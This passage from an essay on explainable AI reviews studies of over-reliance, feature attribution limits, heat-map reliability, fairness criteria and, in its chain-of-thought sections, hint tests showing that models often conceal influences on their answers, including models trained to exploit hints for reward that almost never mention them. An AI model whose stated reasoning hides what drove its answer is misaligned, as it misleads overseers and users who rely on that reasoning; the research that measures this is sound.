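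The participants were lay people who earned a flat fee and had only a few minutes' experience with the model. A professional valuer who used the formula every day might well have questioned the $350,000. Still, a formula with two features is about as readable as a model can get, and being able to read it did not help these users catch its worst mistake. The students who spotted the wolf classifier's flaw had an easier task because they were judging the model as a whole and did not have to decide when to follow it.

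### Explanations that people could check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. Someone given advice by a system can do the task herself, check the advice or just follow it, and she weighs the effort of each against the likely benefit. An explanation will make her more careful only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

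They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often overall. A maze that size is hard to solve by eye, but it is fairly easy to check whether a highlighted path crosses a wall.

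Other participants got the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". Checking these against the maze was tedious, and they did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People accepted wrong advice less often when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This makes it harder to generalise from experiments with low or flat pay to doctors and judges, who have more at stake but also less time.

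The maze results are good evidence that explanations can improve reliance, but they come from a favourable case. The researchers made sure that every mistake left a visible trace. An unbroken path to an exit also proves that the exit is right, so participants could check the answer without understanding how the system worked. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, because they rarely let the person verify the answer.

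In some real tasks, as in the mazes, people can check the system's answer. A doctor can see whether an outline follows the edge of the heart on a scan, and a programmer can run the code that a language model has written. But no explanation of a score lets a loan officer check whether an applicant will repay, or lets anyone check whether a person will commit another crime. So explanations probably help people least in deciding when to rely on high-stakes forecasts like these, for which people most often demand them.

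### Wrong explanations and fluent ones

In most of these experiments, the danger is that an explanation makes wrong advice look right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied correct advice with incorrect explanations. They asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style with either no help, advice alone, advice with correct explanations or advice with incorrect ones. Participants then classified buildings without help.

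Incorrect explanations made people perform worse while they had the advice. People also did worse afterwards, because they had learned false rules for telling the styles apart. A bank that counted only how often its officers followed correct advice would miss this later harm. The harm matters wherever people are supposed to supervise a system, because someone who has learned false rules from the system is less able to notice its mistakes.

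Language models make the problem more pressing because they can explain an answer fluently whether or not it is right. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and Lombrozo varied what came with a language model's answers. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, explanations made people rely on the answers more. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. That fits the maze results, because sources and contradictions both give people something to check.

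Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. Evaluators screened proposals with no AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each one, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The recommendation alone brought their decisions closer to those of four human experts, but adding the rationale did not bring them any closer. Agreement with the experts is an imperfect standard, since they may be wrong about which proposals are good. But the experiment found the same result as Bansal and colleagues, this time using explanations written by a language model.

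Explanations can also be written to mislead. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the same randomised trial, adds that such explanations can make people believe false information more than they would without AI. The trial shows that people can't judge whether an explanation is true by how convincing it sounds, although ordinary users are not usually dealing with a model told to deceive them.

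### Other ways to guide reliance

One simpler alternative to explanations is a confidence percentage, like the one in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Some participants set themselves a threshold, such as 85%, and distrusted the system when its confidence was lower. This works only if the percentages are accurate, and it doesn't help with mistakes that the system makes with high confidence.

Cabrera (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people in advance about groups of cases on which the system tended to fail. Jacovi and colleagues had this sort of information in mind when they said that a narrower contract can hold where a broad one fails. The descriptions improved accuracy, though not mainly in the way Cabrera expected. People corrected the system's known failures only inconsistently, but they followed it more often on the remaining cases,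 where it was more reliable. Defenders of tested reliability can cite this result, since anyone with a good set of test cases can find such groups without explaining individual outputs. Explanations might still help developers find them.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge a design by how much trust it produces.

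### What the public wants

People may want explanations for reasons other than knowing when to rely on a system. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI systems to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same conditions.

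Two British citizens' juries, which had longer to think, reached a more mixed view. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe them in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but in non-medical cases such as selecting job applicants, they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more.

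The jurors who favoured explainability wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and wanted biases to be easier to find and correct. The experiments on reliance don't address either purpose. A rejected job applicant can benefit from an explanation even if it doesn't make the recruiter more accurate. Both projects also asked people to assume a conflict between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin thinks is often unnecessary. The answers therefore can't show that the public would accept a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

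### What would settle the question

Most of the experiments test lay people who spend less than an hour on an unfamiliar classification task. They can't show what happens when a radiologist has worked with the same system for a year and learned what its explanations look like when it is wrong. Haag's figures also don't cover speed or learning, and most of his studies used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about interpretable models. Atf and Lewis focused on systems other than generative AI.

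Repeating the same kind of experiment with more people would be expensive. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations four times out of five, an experiment needs roughly 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each group, or about 1,900 for an effect of 0.09 and 6,300 for 0.05. Few hospitals or banks could supply that many professionals. It would be more useful to vary how easily people can check the explanations and look for the large effects that the maze experiments predict.

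An informative trial would have professionals work for several months on cases like those they handle at work. Researchers would randomly assign some to see advice with a confidence score, and others to see an explanation as well. They would report separately how much of the right advice and how much of the wrong advice each group followed. Medicine would suit such a trial better than lending, because a later biopsy can show whether the doctor or the system was right, while a bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

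The trial should also include the test that follows from Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust. Partway through, the researchers would replace the system with a worse version for some of the doctors, using stored cases so that no patient came to harm. If explanations support warranted trust, doctors who see them should reduce their reliance sooner than doctors who see only the confidence score. If they don't, the explanations are helping them no more than polished screens helped the loan officer. The researchers would need to know beforehand whether the explanations accurately described the model, because doctors would be right to ignore inaccurate ones.

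## Do explanations describe what the system actually does?

An explanation can misdescribe a model without anyone being dishonest. Rudin argued that every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, but that leaves open how often they are wrong and whether they are wrong on the questions people most want answered.

### Dividing a score among its features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, one of the most popular feature attribution methods, applies them to models. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

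To explain a score, the bank starts from the average for a background group, such as its past applicants. It gives everyone in the group this applicant's income, recalculates the average and credits the change to income. Next it gives everyone her debts as well and credits the further change to debt. It carries on until everyone has all of her values and the average equals her score. A feature's credit depends on when its turn comes, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For feature *j* out of *n*, it is

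φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) )

Here *v*(*S*) is the average score when everyone has her values for the features in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *j*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. There are other ways to define *v*, but people mainly use this one in practice, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

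SHAP values always add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. This property, called completeness, is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it seems to leave nothing unexplained.

Two hypothetical models each take two yes-or-no features, *x* and *y*. Model A outputs 1 if exactly one feature is on. Model B outputs 1 − 0.5*x* − 0.5*y*.

| Features switched on | Model A | Model B |
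|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we want to explain the output when both features are on, and the background contains all four combinations equally often. Both models' outputs average 0.5 over this background. In model A, fixing *x* leaves the average at 0.5, and then fixing *y* lowers it to 0. So *x* gets 0 if it is fixed first and −0.5 if it is fixed second, which averages to −0.25. In model B, fixing the first feature lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.25, and fixing the second lowers it to 0, so *x* gets −0.25 in either order. The same holds for *y* in both models.

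Both models output 0, and both get the explanation "−0.25 for *x*, −0.25 for *y*". A user would naturally conclude that the two features are lowering the output and that switching them off would raise it. Switching both off raises the output to 1 in model B but leaves it at 0 in model A.

An attribution can also have the wrong sign. Any model that outputs 0 with both features on, *t* with only one on and 2 − 2*t* with neither gets this same explanation. If *t* is −1, switching off one of the two features lowers the output from 0 to −1, even though that feature's attribution is negative.

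Even when calculated correctly, a Shapley value measures how a feature moved an average, not what would happen if someone changed the feature.

### Attributions against coin tosses

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Imagine an applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. She looks at the attribution for income and applies some rule, such as "if it's negative, earn more". Among all the models in which more income helps, her rule has some lowest chance of being right, and it has another among the models in which more income hurts. If she tossed a coin instead, both chances would be 0.5, which adds up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the attributions can beat that:

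(lowest chance when more income helps) + (lowest chance when it hurts) ≤ 1

The proof relies on the fact that an attribution depends partly on how the model scores people in the background group who are quite unlike this applicant. Suppose more income raises her score in one model and lowers it in another. You can change how each model scores people far from her, without changing its behaviour near her, until both give income the same attribution, so she sees the same number whichever model the bank uses.

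The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete and also linear. Linearity means roughly that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP qualifies, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from some baseline input.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent these. A plain linear model can't, and attributions for linear models are reliable.
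- The feature can take many values, and the background includes some values that aren't close to the applicant's.

Yes-or-no features don't meet the last condition, so models A and B only illustrate the theorem.

SHAP can give an attribution the wrong sign even when no one has designed the model to cause the error. Bilodeau and colleagues took simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution, and proved that for some ordinary backgrounds the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This responds to the objection that SHAP fails only on worst-case models that training on real data wouldn't produce.

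They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images, training ten neural networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

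LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But its success varied across datasets, and nobody could have known in advance where it would work.

Bordt and colleagues advise measuring a property directly, which looks right here. If the applicant wants to know what a higher income would do, the bank can run the model with a higher income. A handful of runs is usually enough to tell whether the output responds to a single feature, provided the output can't change faster than some known rate. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features that change together. Checking whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with a 90% chance of detecting a reaction if there is one, takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is still little computation for whoever has the model, but an applicant would have to ask the bank to do it.

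### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Bordt, von Luxburg and colleagues consider what an explanation teaches the person who receives it. Suppose she knows her score and that the bank's model is a decision tree. Many possible trees would give her that score. An explanation teaches her something substantial only if it narrows this set to a simpler one.

They measure the simplicity of a set of functions *F* by how badly it fits random labels. Take *n* random cases *x*ᵢ, toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in *F* that matches the labels best, and average over many repetitions:

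*R*(*F*) = average of [ the largest value of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) for any *f* in *F* ]

An explanation is informative if *R* is smaller for the functions that fit both her score and the explanation than for the functions that fit only her score.

By this measure, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can match her explanation and still give any output for other people. SHAP becomes informative if she knows that the tree has at most, say, five levels. Similarly, the gradient at her position is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but it becomes informative if she knows that the model's slope is limited and can't change abruptly. Alternatively, the bank can add a guarantee to the explanation that the gradient stays nearly the same for everyone within a certain distance of her.

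A bank that wants its explanations to be informative could publish a limit on how complicated its model is, or on how sharply the model's output can change when the input changes slightly. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions.

I̶t is possible to read too much into "informative" and "uninformative", though.

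A tiny reduction in *R* counts as informative. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income has learned something true and useful, even if she can infer nothing else about the model. Whether that satisfies Article 86 depends on why the law requires the explanation, which can't be determined from the theorems.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

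In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps for image classifiers by comparing maps for trained networks with maps for networks of the same design but with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look different. Schuster and Boge (2025) recount in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that for several methods the maps looked strikingly similar. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a picture will look sensible regardless of what the network has learned.

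Explanation methods also contradict one another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. The gradient method ranks a measure of family history as the most important feature, while SHAP ranks glucose first. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index against diabetes, but LIME counts it in favour. If the patient asked whether her weight contributed to the prediction, these two methods, which are among the most popular, would give opposite answers.

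Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP compares a patient with a background group, while a gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in her own values. But the patient sees only a chart labelled "importance", and the person who chose the method may not know the difference either.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran a much larger test on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 ECGs and trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. The networks' average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. Applying 12 attribution methods to them produced more than 1.5 million heat maps.

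Maps from different families of methods had little in common, though some closely related methods agreed almost perfectly. Maps from the same method also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with average correlations ranging from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the trace.

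A study on atrial fibrillation repeated the 2018 check by replacing the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. With most methods, the maps lost all resemblance to the originals. With three others, including SmoothGrad, the maps still somewhat resembled the originals even when every weight was random.

Finally, they overwrote the 30% of each trace that a method had marked as most important. If the method had marked the right parts, the network should have failed. With SmoothGrad the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance. With most other methods it fell to about 0.75, and with GradCAM only to 0.92, so the network hardly needed the parts that GradCAM had highlighted. SmoothGrad did best on two tests and was among the worst on a third. A hospital that used only one of these tests to choose a method could easily pick a method that fails another test.

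Even an accurate map can be ambiguous. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace, might mean that its height, shape or timing mattered. Arends and colleagues recommend treating the maps as exploratory tools.

### Scoring explanations without an answer key

We don't know the correct explanation of an opaque model, so it's hard to tell which explanation method is best. Rawal and colleagues criticise two common ways of scoring explanations. Some researchers compare an explanation with what experts consider important, for example by checking whether a heat map covers the dog in a picture. But a network may recognise the dog by the carpet, in which case a heat map that covers the dog would score well but be wrong. Other researchers change the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the output changes. This test favours explanation methods that change features in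 the same way as the test does.

One proposal is that an explanation's score should depend on the particular case and model, and should ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The accompanying test takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and uses similar cases from the data to check how well those features alone predict the model's output.

This test avoids both problems but seems open to the mistake Rudin found in the analysis of COMPAS. An explanation that wrongly named race as a factor could do well on the test, because race helps to predict the scores.

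An explanation can also mislead people who use it to learn about the world, even when it describes the model accurately. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists popular methods, including SHAP and LIME, that give importance to variables with no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a bank's income figures include a seasonal bonus that is unrelated to repayment, and a separate column records the bonus. A good model subtracts the bonus from the income. An explanation that gives importance to the bonus column is then faithful, because the model uses that column, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude that bonuses make people default.

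### Consistency as a minimum

Without an answer key, Schuster and Boge argue, people can at least require explanations to be consistent. They propose two criteria. "Explanation method robustness" applies to one method at a time. The method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. If *z* is a case together with its output and *X*(*z*) is its explanation, then

- if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) < ε, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) < δ;
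- if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > ε′, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) > δ′.

Here *d*′ measures how different two cases are, and *d* measures how different two explanations are. The thresholds depend on the context. The second requirement can be relaxed to hold only most of the time, because the same explanation is sometimes right for different cases. Both requirements also apply to whole models.

"Explanatory robustness" then requires that methods with the same goal agree when they explain the same case and not agree when they explain different cases. Their agreement is meaningful only if the methods have already met the first criterion.

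The criteria classify the known failures quite well. Heat maps that look alike for trained and random networks violate the requirement to explain different models differently, as do Rudin's matching maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The diabetes example violates explanatory robustness if the four methods share a goal.

Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and concede that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting them correlates with being correct. Agreement between methods may not be strong evidence of correctness, because in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof every complete and linear method gives the bent model the same attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could give an applicant's income identical attributions and still be useless for predicting whether earning more would help her.

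### Reasoning text and the hint test

Many language models write out a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. This seems better than a heat map because it reads like an explanation and the model produces it before the answer rather than afterwards.

Researchers check its fidelity with hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
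3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached an answer is to measure how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

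Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Excluding the sixth kind, which only reordered the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Larger models were not clearly better.

The higher scores in Young's test may not mean that reasoning had become more faithful in a year, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% there after Chen and colleagues had put it at 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judges may have applied different standards.

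The choice of judge alone can change the result a great deal, as Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows by scoring the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the answers that the search had missed gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The gap between the last two depends heavily on the hint:

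| Hint | Influenced answers | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

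The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model notes the professor's opinion, claims to work the problem out independently and then gives the professor's answer, its reasoning should be counted by the phrase search but not by Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

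The stricter question is the right one for fidelity, because reasoning that mentions a hint and then gives a different reason for the answer is misleading. But it's harder to judge, and Young didn't check the judges against human labels. The test is also noisy. A model may change its answer to a hard question just because the prompt is different, and it will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. Such cases count as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect. This matters most for weak hints, like the one about a previous answer, which changed only about 11% of answers.

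People who read only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases where the hint influenced the answer, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 influenced answers mentioned the hint.

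### When the reasoning matters to the answer

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful because the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at many different points and tried to work out the final answer in three ways. They trained a small program, called a probe, to read it from the model's internal activity, made the model answer on the spot, and asked another language model whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

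On easier questions, which mostly need recall, the probe could often read the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. The model had in effect already settled on an answer while its text still treated the question as open. On graduate-level science questions, the answer in DeepSeek-R1 became readable to the probe at about the same time as it appeared in the text, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to reach it. In GPT-OSS-120B, the probe was still ahead of the text on these harder questions, but by less than on the easier ones.

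Passages in which the model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift. So these passages at least partly reflect changes inside the model, although they didn't reliably occur at the same moment as the shift.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argued that reasoning text can be fluent and plausible without matching the computation behind the answer, so people shouldn't treat it as an explanation without further evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took the other side of the dispute that year, arguing that the text can be highly informative even when it is incomplete.

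They are mostly answering different questions. Suppose a hint sways a model in half of its cases, and that its reasoning never acknowledges a hint that had no effect. When the reasoning does acknowledge the hint, you know that the hint mattered. When it doesn't, the chance that the hint mattered anyway is

0.5 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [ 0.5 × (1 − *r*) + 0.5 ]

where *r* is the rate of acknowledgement. At 39% the chance is 38%, at 70% it is 23%, and at 90% it is 9%. Someone who reads many transcripts in search of problems gains a lot from text like this, as METR says. A person who has been refused a loan has only one transcript, and if it doesn't mention her postcode, she can't conclude that her postcode played no part. Barez and colleagues are right about her.

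*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three failures, and hint tests detect only the first. The model may justify an answer it has already reached. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers test for the second failure by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse, and for the third by paraphrasing it.

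No leading developer reports a full set of these tests, according to Davies and Bearman, whose survey runs to October 2026. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which still occurs but has become less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically.

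### Uses that survive

Explanations have been most useful when someone used them to form a suspicion and then checked it by other means. LIME's explanations led to the suspicion about the newsgroup classifier, and the test on new websites confirmed it. If LIME had been wrong, that test would have exposed the mistake, and only some work would have been wasted. Similarly, a developer who reads a chain of thought to find out why a model's code failed can check what it suggests by running the corrected code.

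Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist took a greater risk when he let a heat map persuade him to overrule the system. If the map was as loosely connected with the output as GradCAM's maps were in the ECG test, it gave him no good reason to overrule it. He could have checked this by covering the highlighted pixels and running the system again.

Researchers could test explanation methods on models whose workings they know. They could train classifiers with planted faults, such as a wolf classifier that relies on snow, and count how often each method finds the fault and how often it reports one that isn't there. They could also ask people to predict how a model will respond to altered cases, giving some people an explanation and others the results of a few direct trials. If the explanation doesn't help more than the trial results, a bank might as well show applicants those results instead.

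Hint tests for chains of thought need several judges, a human-labelled sample, and the same hints across studies. They also need control prompts that replace the hints with irrelevant remarks, to measure how many answers would have changed anyway. Until tests meet these conditions, a rise from 39% to 75% could mean that the models have improved or only that the test has changed.

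## Can an explanation show that a system is fair?

Suppose the bank has an accurate explanation of its lending model, and it shows that the model gives race and sex no weight. The model could still favour one group over another, so the explanation doesn't show that the model is fair.

An explanation that gives no weight to race or sex doesn't show that a system is fair, because other features can stand in for them. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and a bank lends to everyone there and nobody else. An accurate explanation of any refusal would put all the weight on address and none on race, yet the bank would approve four times as many people from group A as from an equally large group B. Address here is a proxy for a protected attribute, the legal term for a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

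An explanation that lists the address gives someone a reason to check who lives where. An explanation helps less if the proxy is a combination of twenty features that each look harmless, and it may not help at all if the fault is in what the developers trained the model to predict.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but its developers had deliberately left out race.

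The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated removing this gap by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

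This happened because the algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, which its developers had used as a stand-in for how ill the patients would be. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had worse access to care and because doctors treated them differently. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the hospital was using it to measure need, and for that purpose it was biased.

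An explanation of one patient's score would probably not have revealed any of this. It would have correctly shown that her diagnoses and past bills produced the score, and her doctor would have found those reasons sensible. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

The researchers could trace the cause of the bias only because they knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They trained their own versions on the hospital's data and found that the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted total costs, and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic illnesses. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost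 cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Fixing the algorithm therefore required openness about what it was trained to predict, but not reasons for individual scores.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

Anyone who looks for bias by comparing outcomes has to decide which outcomes should be equal. People disagreed about this with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. ProPublica's journalists found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, because about the same share of Black and White defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

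Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and the score misses about the same share of reoffenders in each. Four quantities are involved. The base rate *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low-risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. In any group, they satisfy

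false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 25%, and both groups have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the false positive rates are 20% and about 7%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
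| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 200 ÷ 250 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 50 ÷ 250 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 50 ÷ 750 = 6.7% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as such a person in group B. A court could require a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and keep the miss rates unchanged. The score would then wrongly rate 150 people in group B as high-risk. Its precision there would fall to 200 ÷ 350, or 57%, so a high-risk rating would imply a different chance of reoffending in each group.

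In the COMPAS data, the base rates of recorded reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. These rates depend partly on whom the police watch most closely, so unequal treatment may explain some of the difference. The formula holds for the recorded rates regardless of what caused the difference between them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no ratings. They set three conditions:

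- Within each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% should reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- The people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem covers every way of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human judges.

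This limit therefore applies to interpretable models too. Anyone can read the three-rule list that CORELS produced from the Florida data, but a court can't learn from it whether to equalise false alarms or precision. That choice depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. If a high-risk rating keeps people in jail, there is a strong case for caring most about those it wrongly keeps there. If a high score gets people a place on a helpful programme, as it did with the health algorithm, the people it misses matter more.

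### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Some people will still judge a model's fairness from its explanations, and the explanations may be better for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four methods that explain a black box by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. They used data on incomes, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and measured fidelity (how closely the simpler model matches the black box) separately by sex or race.

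Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for the worst-served group it was up to 21% below the overall average. An auditor who looked only at average fidelity would miss these gaps. Balancing or reweighting the groups when fitting the explanations narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a result about what happens when someone uses the simpler model to judge the black box. If an "error" is the simpler model's output minus the black box's output, then

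(gap in approval rates in the explanation) − (gap in the black box) = difference between the two groups' average errors

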